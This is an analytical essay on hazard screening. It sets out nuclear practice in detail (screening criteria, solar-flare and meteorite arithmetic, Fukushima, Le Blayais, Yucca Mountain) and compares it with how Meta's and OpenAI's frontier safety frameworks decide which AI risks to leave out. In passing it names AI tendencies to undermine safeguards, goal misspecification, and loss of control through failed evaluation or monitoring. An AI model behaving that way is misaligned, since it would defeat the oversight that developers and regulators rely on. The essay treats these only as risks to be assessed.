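# Screening out AI hazards: grounds for dismissal and safeguards against wrongly dismissed hazards

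## What it means to screen a hazard out

Hazard screening is the step in a risk assessment where assessors review a long list of possible sources of harm and decide which ones need detailed study. To screen a hazard out is to drop it at this step. Nuclear engineers have the most developed rules for doing this. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, make the same kind of decision when they choose which dangers to test a new model for.

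Reactor regulation in the United States has a working definition of screening. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines it as any process that sorts items into or out of an analysis on defined criteria. The glossary also quotes a narrower definition from the engineering standard for reactor risk studies, in which assessors eliminate an item because it contributes negligibly to the probability of an accident or to its consequences. So whoever screens out a hazard is making a claim about its size before anyone has studied it closely. The criterion can be qualitative (a reason, such as that no tsunami reaches the middle of a continent) or quantitative (a number that a rough estimate has to stay below).

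### Hazards and risks

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which applies safety engineering to frontier AI, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The NRC uses earthquakes to illustrate the difference between a hazard, a hazard event and risk. The earthquake is the hazard, and shaking at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 times the acceleration of gravity counts as three separate hazard events. After the weakest, operators typically shut the reactor down by hand. For the two stronger ones, analysts typically assume that the plant loses its outside power supply. To assess the risk, analysts also need to estimate how often the ground shakes that hard and how the plant would fare.

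AI hazards are less tangible than physical ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reserves "hazard" for things with an inherent capacity to harm, such as high voltage or a pathogen, and places hazards in a wider class of "risk sources" that also includes poor data and unclear decision authority. For frontier AI, regulators look at what a model can do (attack computer systems, for instance), what it tends to do (state falsehoods), and what its tools and access permit. A model's ability to find software vulnerabilities is a hazard in the plain sense of a source of possible harm, even if nobody has misused it.

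### One hazard from list to monitoring

General risk standards divide an assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation, followed by treatment of the risk (Koessler and Schuett, 2023, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*). Nuclear practice puts screening between identification and detailed analysis. A solar flare is a convenient example because Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), who work for the reactor designer Westinghouse, have published the screening arithmetic in *Screening of Other External Hazards*.

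A solar flare is on the list of hazards because it can drive electric currents through transmission lines, destabilise the grid and cut a plant off from outside power. It may also disturb digital control systems, which newer plants use more than older ones do.

The measure used in screening comes from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which estimates how often accidents occur by modelling the sequences of events that lead to them. A complete PRA of a nuclear plant covers damage to the reactor core, then the release of radioactive material, then the harm to people outside the plant. Its first result is the core damage frequency, the estimated number of times per year that a reactor core would be damaged. To screen a hazard, assessors skip the full model and multiply a rough estimate of how often the hazard occurs by a rough estimate of how likely it is to damage the core when it does.

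A magnetic storm stronger than the one of March 1989 comes about 0.0196 times a year, or once in roughly fifty years. If it knocks out the grid, a reactor of recent design suffers core damage with a probability of about one in a million, or less. For flares larger than any on record, Fiely and colleagues use a statistical convention that counts zero observations in 400 years as half an event, which gives 0.00125 a year, and they again multiply by one in a million. Together:

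0.0196 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.00125 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ per year

Whether that is negligible depends on the cut-off. Assessors of older plants have typically dropped hazards that contribute less than 10⁻⁶ a year, which would exclude the flare. But the newest reactors have a much lower baseline risk, and under NRC guidance assessors should adjust the cut-off to the baseline. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ a year, they would keep the flare in the assessment.

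Analysts refine the estimate for any hazard they do not screen out. For large flares, Fiely and colleagues expect this to require the underlying physics as well as statistics, because the observational record is so thin.

In the decision step, someone compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk and either accepts the risk or orders more protection. American reactor regulation is "risk-informed" at this step, which for the NRC means that decision-makers combine PRA results with other factors, such as engineering design features. A low risk estimate therefore supports accepting a hazard but is not enough by itself.

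Screened-out hazards still need monitoring because conditions change after the decision. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, guidance from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, lists annual surveillance of hazard data as one of the things that may lead assessors to return to the screening step.

In AI the sequence is harder to see. None of the five stages that Ziosi and colleagues take from existing standards (planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation) is called screening. Developers still screen hazards, and much of this happens when they write a frontier safety framework, the published rules for which severe risks a company tracks and what it does when a model reaches a set level of capability. Ziosi and colleagues find that many of these frameworks concentrate on model capabilities, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological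 and nuclear weapons, and on certain tendencies, such as undermining safeguards, with less systematic attention to deployment context. A hazard that a framework does not track has no threshold, and quite possibly no test that would reveal it.

Capability evaluations are the main way to analyze the hazards that remain. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, and developers use the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. These tests don't measure how often harm would occur or how severe it would be, so an AI assessment can reach the decision step without a figure like the product of frequency and severity that Fiely and colleagues calculated for the flare.

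### Why assessors screen at all

EPRI's catalogue for nuclear sites lists about 68 external hazards (on the order of 50 natural, 12 man-made and 6 others), and EPRI calls a detailed PRA for every conceivable hazard impractical. It also expects each site to add local hazards that the catalogue misses. Hazards can combine, too. Sixty-eight hazards make 2,278 possible pairs, and larger combinations are also possible, such as a storm that brings both flooding and a landslide. Under EPRI's graded method, assessors therefore screen out the hazards they can with the least effort that the evidence justifies, then look at combinations involving those that remain.

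Meteorites show the effect of a strict screening cut-off. Fiely and colleagues sorted them into 17 size classes, worked out how wide an area each would devastate, and estimated just over 6 × 10⁻⁸ damaging strikes per year at a given site. That is several times the lowered cut-off for new reactors, so the hazard would need further study, although part of the total comes from objects so large that the impact would do much more harm than the damaged reactor. They conclude that this further study does not measurably benefit public safety. Westinghouse has a commercial interest in cheaper screening, so the conclusion deserves some caution, but the meteorite example is hard to dispute. Studying meteorites takes specialists' time away from fire and earthquakes, which dominate the estimated risk of the company's own AP1000 reactor.

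Screening can also be partial. The NRC describes a variant in which assessors select the significant events for detailed analysis and assess the rest with simpler, usually pessimistic methods.

The problem of long hazard lists is worse for AI developers because people put a general-purpose model to uses its developer never planned, whereas a reactor has one purpose and a fixed site. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. These organisations' hazard lists may look manageable partly because they are incomplete.

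### Accepted, mitigated, or never listed

People may stop considering a hazard for several reasons, which are easily confused. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order of preference in safety engineering. Engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. If they cannot, they reduce the risk by making harm less likely or less severe. A named "risk owner" then either accepts the remaining risk or puts more resources into reducing it, with a record of what was done.

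Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, which it picks up from its training data. The data are too vast for the developer to remove all of that knowledge. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and then decides what to do about the remaining risk. The developer can take these steps only if someone has examined the hazard. Accepting a risk means stating roughly how large it is and that its owner will bear it, while screening out a hazard means judging it too small to be worth measuring.

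Screening is hard to distinguish from mitigation when assessors dismiss a hazard because a safeguard is in place. Suppose a developer drops cyberattack from its list because it has a filter to block malicious requests. The hazard still exists and is only controlled by the filter, but once it is off the list, nobody has a standing reason to check whether the filter works. A developer that keeps the hazard on the list and records the filter as its control still has that reason. If the filter then fails, the developer can treat the problem as a failed control and improve the filter.

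Failing to list a hazard is different from dismissing one. Draft NRC guidance on uncertainty in PRA distinguishes phenomena that nobody has recognised from factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for modelling. When a hazard is dismissed, someone has recognised it, given a reason for leaving it out and, with luck, written the reason down, so a later reviewer can test it. An unlisted hazard leaves no such record, so finding it takes a wider search, using structured brainstorming, taxonomies of known risks or records of past incidents. Those sources also have gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports and may favour the most publicised events over the most probable or most severe ones.

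### Two errors that do not cost the same

Assessors can wrongly keep for detailed analysis a hazard that does not matter (a false positive), or wrongly screen out a hazard that matters (a false negative).

Analysts correct a false positive at the next step, when they study the hazard and find that it contributes almost nothing to the risk. The error wastes only their time. The ordinary process has no later step that would correct a false negative. Under the American standard, a hazard that meets one screening criterion "does not require further modeling in the PRA", as Fiely and colleagues put it. The total risk estimate then omits that hazard's contribution, so decision-makers see a figure that is too low and have no indication of the error.

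Comparing expected costs shows how sure assessors should be before they drop a hazard. Let *c* be the cost of a full analysis, *L* the loss if a hazard that matters goes untreated, and *p* the probability that the hazard matters. Keeping the hazard costs *c* and dropping it costs *pL* on average, so dropping it is cheaper only when *p* is below *c*/*L*. If the loss would be ten thousand times the cost of the analysis, assessors need to be more than 99.99 per cent sure that the hazard does not matter. This assumes that an analysis would find the problem and lead to effective protection. The case for keeping the hazard is weaker if it might not. The calculation also treats hazards one at a time, while a team with a fixed budget must choose among them.

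False positives are also easier for a team to notice than false negatives. Each false positive produces an expensive study that ends in a tiny risk estimate, and a team that accumulates such studies will want to screen out more hazards. The complaint about meteorites and solar flares is of this kind, and it may well be justified. But the team cannot count its wrong dismissals until an accident or an outside check exposes one, so its experience pushes it mostly towards dismissing more.

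A false negative need not be permanent. Protection built for one hazard sometimes covers another that was wrongly dismissed. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty also recommends a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action to deal with what a PRA leaves out. Such a programme catches a wrong dismissal only if it covers dismissed hazards too. It also has to keep running, because a dismissal that was correct when made can become wrong. EPRI describes screening results as a snapshot of the plant and its surroundings, which changes in climate, land use or nearby industry can make out of date. An AI model's circumstances can change much faster, for instance when its developer gives it new tools.

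### Who screens AI hazards

Developers make most of these decisions. They write the frameworks and run many of the tests, and third-party evaluators run others. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues observe that the Act's accompanying code of practice treats evaluations as a primary means of examining a model.

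It is not settled who should decide which hazards count. Feakins and colleagues point out that one influential proposal for AI safety arguments covers only catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while another covers a broader range, including help with making weapons. They ask whether a flaw such as goal misspecification, where a developer has trained a model towards an objective that differs from the intended one, becomes a hazard only once the foreseeable damage reaches the billions. A developer that adopts the narrow definition has screened out every lesser outcome of that flaw before the assessment begins, and may have no record of doing so.

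## The qualitative grounds for dropping a hazard

Nuclear assessors have less freedom than AI developers to exclude a hazard by definition. To drop one, they must show that it meets a published criterion, and they try the qualitative criteria first because these take the least work. Under EPRI's current guidance, which has four qualitative criteria, assessors can drop a hazard if it cannot occur at the site, if it develops slowly enough for staff to protect the plant in time, if the plant is already designed to withstand a worse one, or if it cannot damage anything the plant needs for a safe shutdown.

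Assessors sometimes have only a qualitative reason for dropping a hazard. Lin (2014), in *Insights from the Analyses of Other External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants*, points out that some hazards arise only in particular soils or rock, so a site may have no data for estimating their frequency. The growth of clams and algae in cooling water is also hard to express as a number of events per year. Without a calculation to support it, the decision to drop such a hazard is sound only if the reason is true of that plant and remains true.

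### How the list came about

Ravindra and Banon (1992) described the procedure for the NRC in *Methods for External Event Screening Quantification*, whose manuscript they had completed in 1985. Analysts identify all external events, do a first screening, apply a bounding analysis (a deliberately pessimistic calculation), and study in depth only what remains. Ravindra and Banon also reviewed the plants' published PRAs, in which earthquakes, floods, fires and extreme winds mattered and every other external event contributed negligibly to risk. This result helps explain why the other events get such brief treatment, though it describes the plants of that period.

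Two American engineering societies, ASME and ANS, later included screening in their joint standard for PRA. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) summarises the standard's 2013 edition. Assessors must identify every hazard that may affect the site, apply a defined set of criteria, document each exclusion and confirm it by walking through the plant and its surroundings. They may also drop a hazard that meets the criteria in the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to judge licence applications. Assessors who do this are trusting the NRC to have made those criteria strict enough.

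EPRI built its guidance largely on this standard. It published the first version in December 2011, nine months after the Fukushima accident, and revised it in 2015 after many of its member utilities had tried it. The 2015 report recommends seven qualitative criteria, which EPRI selected from a longer list. Its current summary names the four above.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Canadian standards body have similar lists, but both include a ground that is not among EPRI's four. They allow a hazard to be dropped if it already falls within the definition of another, as a storm surge falls within flooding. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that recent American licence applications do not rely on this ground alone. That caution makes sense because the ground only moves the hazard into another analysis, and someone still has to check that the other analysis covers it.

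### The hazard cannot occur at the site

EPRI lets assessors drop a hazard that is geographically impossible at the site. Its example, a tsunami at an inland plant, is about as safe a dismissal as anyone could make. The IAEA's wording is looser and covers hazards that cannot occur close enough to the plant to affect it. One Canadian rule requires only that the plant be "sufficiently distant" from the phenomenon. Assessors who dismiss a hazard because of its distance are assuming that they know every way the hazard or its effects could reach the plant.

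Forest fires show how that assumption can fail. Lin explains that operators pave most of the site and clear the surrounding land, so a fire outside the boundary has nothing to burn on its way in. But Lin also says that a forest fire can cut or degrade the outside power supply, clog ventilation filters and make it hard for staff to see and breathe, and distance from the flames does not protect against any of these. For smoke, Lin relies on detectors and on dampers that operators close by hand, so this protection depends on equipment and staff working as they should. Choi, Itoi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards*, keep toxic gas and spreading fire from forest fires on their preliminary list for Japanese plants.

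Distance can also become a less reliable ground for dismissing a hazard. Analysts estimate the frequency of aircraft crashes partly from how much traffic passes near the plant, which they could long judge from a map of airways. Lin notes that most flights now use satellite navigation to take the shortest route and do not strictly follow the airways. A plant far from any airway may therefore have a lot of traffic overhead.

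Ice jams, which can flood a site or block its water intake, are a less obvious case. According to Lin, heavy river traffic and warm water from industry upstream can both make a jam less likely. If assessors dropped the hazard because of the warm water, their decision depends on a factory that someone else runs. If that factory closes, the river may start to jam even though nothing at the plant has changed.

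### It develops slowly enough for protective action

Under EPRI's second criterion, staff must be able to complete the protective action "with high confidence" before the hazard affects the plant. The IAEA's version requires enough resources as well as enough time. The Canadian standard requires enough time either to eliminate the threat or to respond adequately to it.

This ground assumes that someone at the plant is watching for the hazard, that the response works, and that staff will be free to carry it out when needed. It is therefore similar to dismissing a hazard because a safeguard is in place, and it has the same drawback. An AI developer would be making the same assumptions if it set a hazard aside because it expected to see warning signs first.

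Lin applies the ground to biological growth in cooling-water systems. He writes that assessors can generally drop this hazard because it occurs slowly and staff can monitor, control and mitigate it. According to Lin, chlorine and other oxidising chemicals work on most growth but generally not on clams, which need a different kind of chemical. Plants can apply chlorine only for limited periods because of pollution concerns, and many have replaced it with sodium hypochlorite, which controls microbial fouling and corrosion less well. At a plant that has clams in its water and treats it only with chlorine, the growth would be slow enough to meet the criterion, but the treatment would still fail.

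A hazard can also have both a slow and a fast form. Gradual fouling of a cooling-water intake gives months of warning. But the Nuclear Energy Agency reports that at the Loviisa plant in Finland, analysts identified a blocked intake as the largest contributor to the risk from severe weather. An assessor who drops "intake blockage" because it develops slowly has considered only the slow form.

Choi and colleagues at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency apply a somewhat stricter test. There must be enough time for preventive measures, and those measures must remove the source of the hazard or greatly reduce its effect on safety. Their examples are snowfall and typhoons, where staff can clear snow and tie down loose objects in advance. Heavy snowfall is still on their list of hazards to keep, which also includes hazards that may matter only in combination with others. Crews can clear snow if they can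 reach the site and have nothing more urgent to do, but neither is certain after a large earthquake.

### The design already covers something worse

Under EPRI's third criterion, a hazard can be dropped if its most severe credible form is no more intense than another hazard the plant is already designed for. High winds from an ordinary storm, for instance, are weaker than those of the tornado in the plant's design basis, the set of conditions that the designers have shown the plant can withstand. The IAEA adds that the two hazards must affect the same equipment in the same way. It also allows a hazard to be dropped if it is much rarer than one the plant can withstand and could not have worse consequences.

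The qualification about "the same way" is easy to overlook. One of the Canadian rules gives the accidental crash of a small aircraft as an example of a hazard that tornado loads cover. This may well be right for the force of the impact, but an aircraft also carries fuel, and a tornado has no equivalent of a fuel fire. Lin remarks that analysts of aircraft crashes consider only impact damage, so a comparison with tornadoes would not reveal that fire had been left out. Choi and colleagues' comparison of hail with tornado debris is safer because both do damage by striking things.

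Deciding what "most severe credible" means is harder. Lin describes the usual licensing method, in which the plant's owner picks a "probable maximum event", supports the choice with historical records, and shows that the plant can withstand it. Since Fukushima, engineers have worried that these events may not be the largest possible. Lin sees no easy solution, because nobody can identify a physical limit for some natural hazards, and designers cannot economically protect a plant against an arbitrarily large event.

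The Nuclear Energy Agency found little information on physical upper limits for phenomena such as weather, but suggests that physics could supply some. The world record rainfall rate is above 1,800 millimetres an hour for a one-minute burst, but only about 400 for storms approaching an hour. In principle, meteorologists could calculate an upper limit on rainfall from the water vapour, temperature and pressure of the local air. Similarly, the depth of the sea bed limits waves, and the height of the dykes can limit the level of a river.

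For many hazards, no such ceiling is available. A European research project on extended risk assessment, which the agency quotes, concluded that analysts must then choose the "maximum credible" event based on its frequency, perhaps as low as once in ten million or a hundred million years. The third ground is therefore often less qualitative than it looks, because an assessor who writes that a hazard's worst credible form lies within the design basis has usually decided, knowingly or not, how rare an event must be before it stops being credible.

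### It cannot damage what the plant needs

EPRI's fourth criterion requires that the hazard, even at its maximum credible intensity, not damage any of the structures, systems and components that the plant relies on for safe shutdown. The IAEA asks more broadly whether the hazard could cause an initiating event (a disturbance of normal operation that could lead to an accident) or degrade a safety system.

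Lin's treatment of hail is a good example of how much work a qualitative argument can involve. Most plant buildings can withstand heavier blows than hail delivers, so he goes through the equipment that stands outdoors:

- Hail can hit only the top of a water tank, and a hole there does not let the water out.
- Valves have strong bodies.
- Enclosures usually protect the instruments that measure tank levels, and often the flexible joints in the piping.
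- Most fans and air-flow switches for the outdoor diesel generators sit underneath the generators' radiators.

This leaves the radiators' cooling coils, which a metal mesh typically covers. Lin judges the mesh strong enough to stop or break up the largest expected hailstone. Any fragment that gets through can be no larger than the holes in the mesh and will have lost most of its speed. Hail can also interrupt the outside power supply, but the PRA for internal events already includes such interruptions in its failure rates.

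The argument is convincing, but it assumes that the list of outdoor equipment is complete, that the mesh is in place and in good condition, and that nobody will later install something fragile beside it. Lin is also writing about plants in general, and qualifies the claims with "typically", "usually" and "often", so an assessor at a particular plant has to check them in person. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *External Hazards PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2012) call for at least one member of an outside review team to do a confirmatory walkdown as well.

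A change in equipment can invalidate the fourth ground even if the hazard itself stays the same. Fiely and colleagues' example of solar flares illustrates this, because flares threaten a newer plant's digital controls as well as the grid.

EPRI concedes that screening thresholds centred on core damage may under-represent other consequences, such as those involving spent fuel. The fourth ground has the same weakness, since a hazard could damage the cooling of spent fuel stored nearby but leave the reactor able to shut down safely. At a site with several reactors, a loss of outside power can affect all of them at once, and the IAEA gives this as an example of a hazard that assessors of such a site may not screen out.

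### How far countries differ

The IAEA, Canadian, Japanese and American lists are worded differently but are recognisably the same. The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey shows larger differences in whether and how countries use them.

German regulators generally specify what a plant must withstand for each hazard instead of using screening criteria. For aircraft, this is the crash of a Phantom fighter jet with a prescribed load over time. Plants must also take into account natural hazards that have no specific rule, but the German requirements do not specify how. Finland requires a PRA of external hazards but has no specific requirements for the screening method. Swiss assessors may drop a hazard if its effect on core or fuel damage frequency is "negligible" or if it passes a numerical test. The Swiss cut-off for core damage is one in a billion per year, a thousandth of the usual American cut-off.

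Only some of these differences are disagreements. Several of the numbers in the survey are frequencies for the events a plant must be designed to survive, rather than screening cut-offs. And a country that prescribes protection against each major hazard has less need to screen. More seriously, the agency complains that many documents give numerical guidance without the reasoning behind it. Without that reasoning, an assessor at an unusual site cannot tell whether the guidance applies. Terminology also varies. The NRC defines "hazard" and "hazard event" separately, while the IAEA's glossary defines only "hazard".

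The survey also mentions that plant risk assessments typically omit armed conflict and pandemics. Both recur at intervals of tens to several hundred years, far more often than most of the hazards that assessors study. The agency writes that screening has removed such events, "purposefully or not". None of the four grounds obviously fits them. Without a record of the decision, nobody can tell whether assessors dismissed these hazards or never listed them.

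### Waste repositories: a reason for leaving out and for putting in

American rules for nuclear waste deal with this problem more directly. For the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the Department of Energy has to predict how buried waste will behave over at least 10,000 years. It bases that prediction on a list of "features, events, and processes". The NRC says this term covers conditions of the geological setting, the deterioration of engineered barriers such as the waste packages, and interactions between natural and engineered barriers.

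Part 63 of the NRC's regulations requires the department to provide the technical basis for "either inclusion or exclusion" of each item. FindLaw's copy, current as of January 2025, has this wording, and CustomsMobile's copy, last checked for updates in February 2026, has the same requirement. Reactor assessors also have to justify exclusions, but the duty to justify inclusions is unusual. It forces the department to explain why it treats two similar processes differently and makes it harder to pad the analysis with harmless items.

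The rule also requires the department to evaluate an item in detail if leaving it out would significantly change the size or timing of radiation doses to the most exposed people, or of releases to the environment, within 10,000 years. Read strictly, this is circular, because nobody can know what an omission would change without first estimating the effect. In practice, the department needs at least a rough calculation for anything it leaves out on the ground that it makes no difference.

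The other ground is probability. Under the current text of the regulation, again as FindLaw reproduces it, the department must leave out anything with an estimated chance of less than one in 100,000,000 per year, and has no discretion to include it as a precaution. An earlier version of the same section, *Limits on performance assessments*, set the limit at one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years of disposal. The two limits are equivalent for an event with a constant yearly probability, since 10,000 years at one in 100,000,000 per year add up to one in 10,000. The annual figure already appears in the 2010 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

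The regulation departs furthest from reactor practice in its separate rules for the period after 10,000 years. The department has to carry forward everything it included for the first 10,000 years and also assess earthquakes and volcanic activity (within the probability limits), climate change, and the general corrosion of engineered barriers. It has to assess corrosion even if it left it out of the first period for making no significant difference there. At a reactor, a hazard can be dropped for being slow because staff can respond, but nobody can count on staff at a repository thousands of years from now, so slow processes are among the main things the analysis has to cover.

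### Fukushima Daiichi: a known hazard and a larger wave

Engineers considered tsunamis when they designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised the design tsunami height to about 6 metres. The tsunami of March 2011 is therefore not a simple case of experts wrongly ruling out a hazard, though it is usually cited as one.

In 2008 TEPCO's engineers instead assumed, as a government panel had concluded, that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast, including the stretch opposite the plant, where none was on record. They calculated that water could then reach 15.7 metres at the site. The ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption, asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it, and did not build new defences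 in the meantime. The 2011 tsunami reached roughly 15 metres. The earthquake had already cut the outside power supply, the water disabled most of the backup, and three reactor cores melted.

TEPCO, the plant's owner, had not screened out tsunamis as a class, but it had underestimated how large one could be. If different strengths of shaking count as separate hazard events, as they do for the NRC, then a 6-metre wave and a 15-metre wave do too, and TEPCO effectively set the larger one aside. None of the four grounds would have allowed that. The plant was on the coast, and the wave would arrive within about an hour of the earthquake, rise far above the design basis, and flood equipment needed to cool the reactors. TEPCO could only have argued that such an earthquake was too unlikely. Its managers had some basis for doubting the panel's estimate, since experts disagreed about it, but that doubt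 was a reason to keep studying the larger wave and protect the plant provisionally.

The Nuclear Energy Agency calls the Fukushima accident the direct result of a combination of external hazards that far exceeded what the operator and regulator expected. But underestimating the tsunami's height was a more basic error than overlooking the combination, because a wave that high would have overwhelmed the plant's defences even if the grid had kept working. The combination made the accident worse, since the earthquake and the tsunami each removed a source of power.

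### Le Blayais: surge and waves together

A combination of hazards caused the flood at Le Blayais, a nuclear plant on the Gironde estuary in south-west France. On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm pushed a surge up the estuary around high tide, and the wind raised waves on top of it. Water went over the dykes, flooded parts of the first two reactor units and disabled several safety-system pumps. The storm also interrupted some of the plant's outside power supply. Operators kept the reactors safe, and no radioactive material escaped.

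The designers had considered flooding and had allowed for a high tide together with a surge, but they had not made adequate allowance for waves on top of that water level. A dyke that is high enough for still water at a given level can be far too low once there are waves. Assessors missed the combination; they had not dismissed the hazard or, for the most part, misjudged its size.

A common cause also makes such a combination much more likely than it appears. Suppose a dangerous surge and dangerous waves each occur once in 100 years. If they were independent, both would occur in the same year about once in 10,000 years, and an assessor might reasonably ignore the pair. But if the same storms produce both, they occur together about once in 100 years.

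### Why dropped hazards need a second look

Choi and colleagues distinguish several ways hazards can coincide. One may trigger another, as an earthquake can trigger a tsunami. Two may share a cause or occur together by chance. The second may also strike later, while damage from the first remains.

Assessors judged each dropped hazard against a plant in normal condition, so their reasons for dropping it may not hold when the plant is not in that condition. Staff can deal with a slow hazard if they are not busy with a fast one. If a wall can withstand a tornado, assessors can drop lesser hazards to it, but that reasoning may fail after an earthquake has cracked the wall. A hazard that damages only the grid is tolerable as long as the emergency generators work.

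Choi and colleagues give the example of a chemical release near the site, which assessors may drop as a single hazard. Combined with another hazard, however, it could keep operators from doing what they need to do or keep people from reaching the site. Choi and colleagues therefore keep chemical releases from vehicle accidents in the set they examine for combinations.

EPRI has assessors look for combinations only among the hazards that survive single screening, so they would drop the chemical release before considering what it might do during a flood. This order keeps the number of pairs manageable. Choi and colleagues reduce the number by grouping similar hazards, such as tornadoes and the debris they throw. Sorting the 25 hazards on their preliminary list for Japanese plants into 16 groups cuts the possible pairs from 300 to 120. They then exclude pairs that cannot physically coincide,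 or that are too rare to matter even if every occurrence damaged the core. The scheme is still at an early stage, and they have not yet worked out how assessors should return to an earlier step after a finding at a later one.

Assessors do not have to reconsider every dropped hazard in every combination. They can use the reason for the original dismissal to decide which combinations to check. If they dropped snow because crews would clear it, they need to revisit it alongside anything that could keep crews away, such as an earthquake or a chemical release. They do not need to revisit a tsunami that they dropped because the plant is hundreds of kilometres inland, since no other hazard on the list changes that distance.

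## How AI developers and EU rules decide which hazards to leave out

AI developers rarely publish grounds for dropping a hazard. Some publish tests that a risk must pass before their frontier safety framework covers it, and leave out any risk that fails one of them. This reverses the default in nuclear assessment, where the assessor has to keep a hazard unless they can show that it meets a screening criterion. A developer may drop a risk if it cannot show that the risk passes every test.

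### The inclusion tests

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of a document previously called the Frontier AI Framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems. Meta seeks to include only outcomes that meet four criteria:

- **Plausible.** Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that it can simulate.
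- **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Without general-purpose AI, nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of perpetrator or at that cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has nearly the same list, based partly on Meta's earlier framework. It adds a fifth test, "measurable", meaning OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Three areas pass all five tests: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

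OpenAI is replacing this framework. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company no longer considers the framework suited to the systems it now builds. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still uses the framework's thresholds to classify the company's newest model.

Four of the five tests resemble one of the nuclear grounds.

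| Test | The developer drops a risk if | Nearest nuclear ground | What the nuclear ground demands in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | it has found no pathway that it can simulate | The hazard cannot occur at the site | Evidence that no pathway exists |
| Catastrophic or severe | the harm would be too small | The hazard cannot damage what the plant needs | A check of the equipment exposed to the hazard |
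| Net new | people can already do the same harm without AI | The design already covers something worse | Evidence that the existing protection works |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | the harm is slow and can be remedied | The hazard develops slowly | High confidence that staff will act in time |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | no evaluation tracks it | None | |

The first row matters most for new kinds of risk. A developer can leave out an AI risk because nobody has yet worked out how it would unfold, which may only mean few people have tried. By contrast, assessors rule out a tsunami at an inland plant because they know the water cannot reach it. Meta concedes in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario.

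Meta relaxes the plausibility test for loss of control. Many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, so Meta does not try to list them. Instead, it counts the failure of certain control mechanisms as the outcome, such as the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in operation, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. This is a sensible way to keep a poorly understood hazard on the list, but Meta's framework gives no general rule for when the final step may be assumed for other risks.

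Which hazards pass the severity test depends heavily on the developer's cut-off, and OpenAI now has two. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would pass this test but fail the one in the *Preparedness Framework*, unless it also caused enormous economic damage.

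An existing harm can count as "net new" if AI makes it much cheaper to cause or lets less skilled people cause it. Meta lists large-scale fraud on this basis. The test also needs a fixed baseline. If developers compared each model with those already on the market, each release might add little risk, and they could dismiss a risk that had grown a great deal over several releases. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

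OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI announces it, and that OpenAI stays more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out. The clause is separate from screening because it concerns how well OpenAI controls a hazard that it has kept on the list.

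Requiring a risk to pass every test makes wrong dismissals more likely. If each test correctly passes 95 per cent of the risks that matter, and errors on different tests are independent, four tests keep about 81 per cent (0.95⁴) of those risks and five keep about 77 per cent. In practice the errors are probably correlated, because a poorly understood risk is likely to fail on both plausibility and measurability. The total loss would then be smaller than these figures suggest, but most of the wrongly dismissed risks would be unfamiliar ones.

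### Harms that build up slowly

The last of Meta's tests has drawn the objection that a harm can be very large without being sudden. Suppose AI-generated material makes public information a little less reliable each year for a decade. There is never a catastrophe, and people can repair part of the damage at any time, but the total harm could still exceed that of an attack that passes all four tests.

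How much the test excludes depends on how one reads it. Taken literally, it excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable, so a slow harm that can't be remedied would stay in. But Meta explains that some catastrophic harms may fail the criteria because they "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Read that way, either property could be enough to exclude a harm, and most harms are at least partly remediable.

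Meta uses the criteria so that it can implement the framework in practice and base decisions about development and deployment on evidence. It calls the excluded harms serious and leaves them to other safety and integrity processes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, gives a related reason: the included risks warrant special governance measures because of their scale, the credible pathway to extreme harm and the possibility of instantaneous or irreversible effects.

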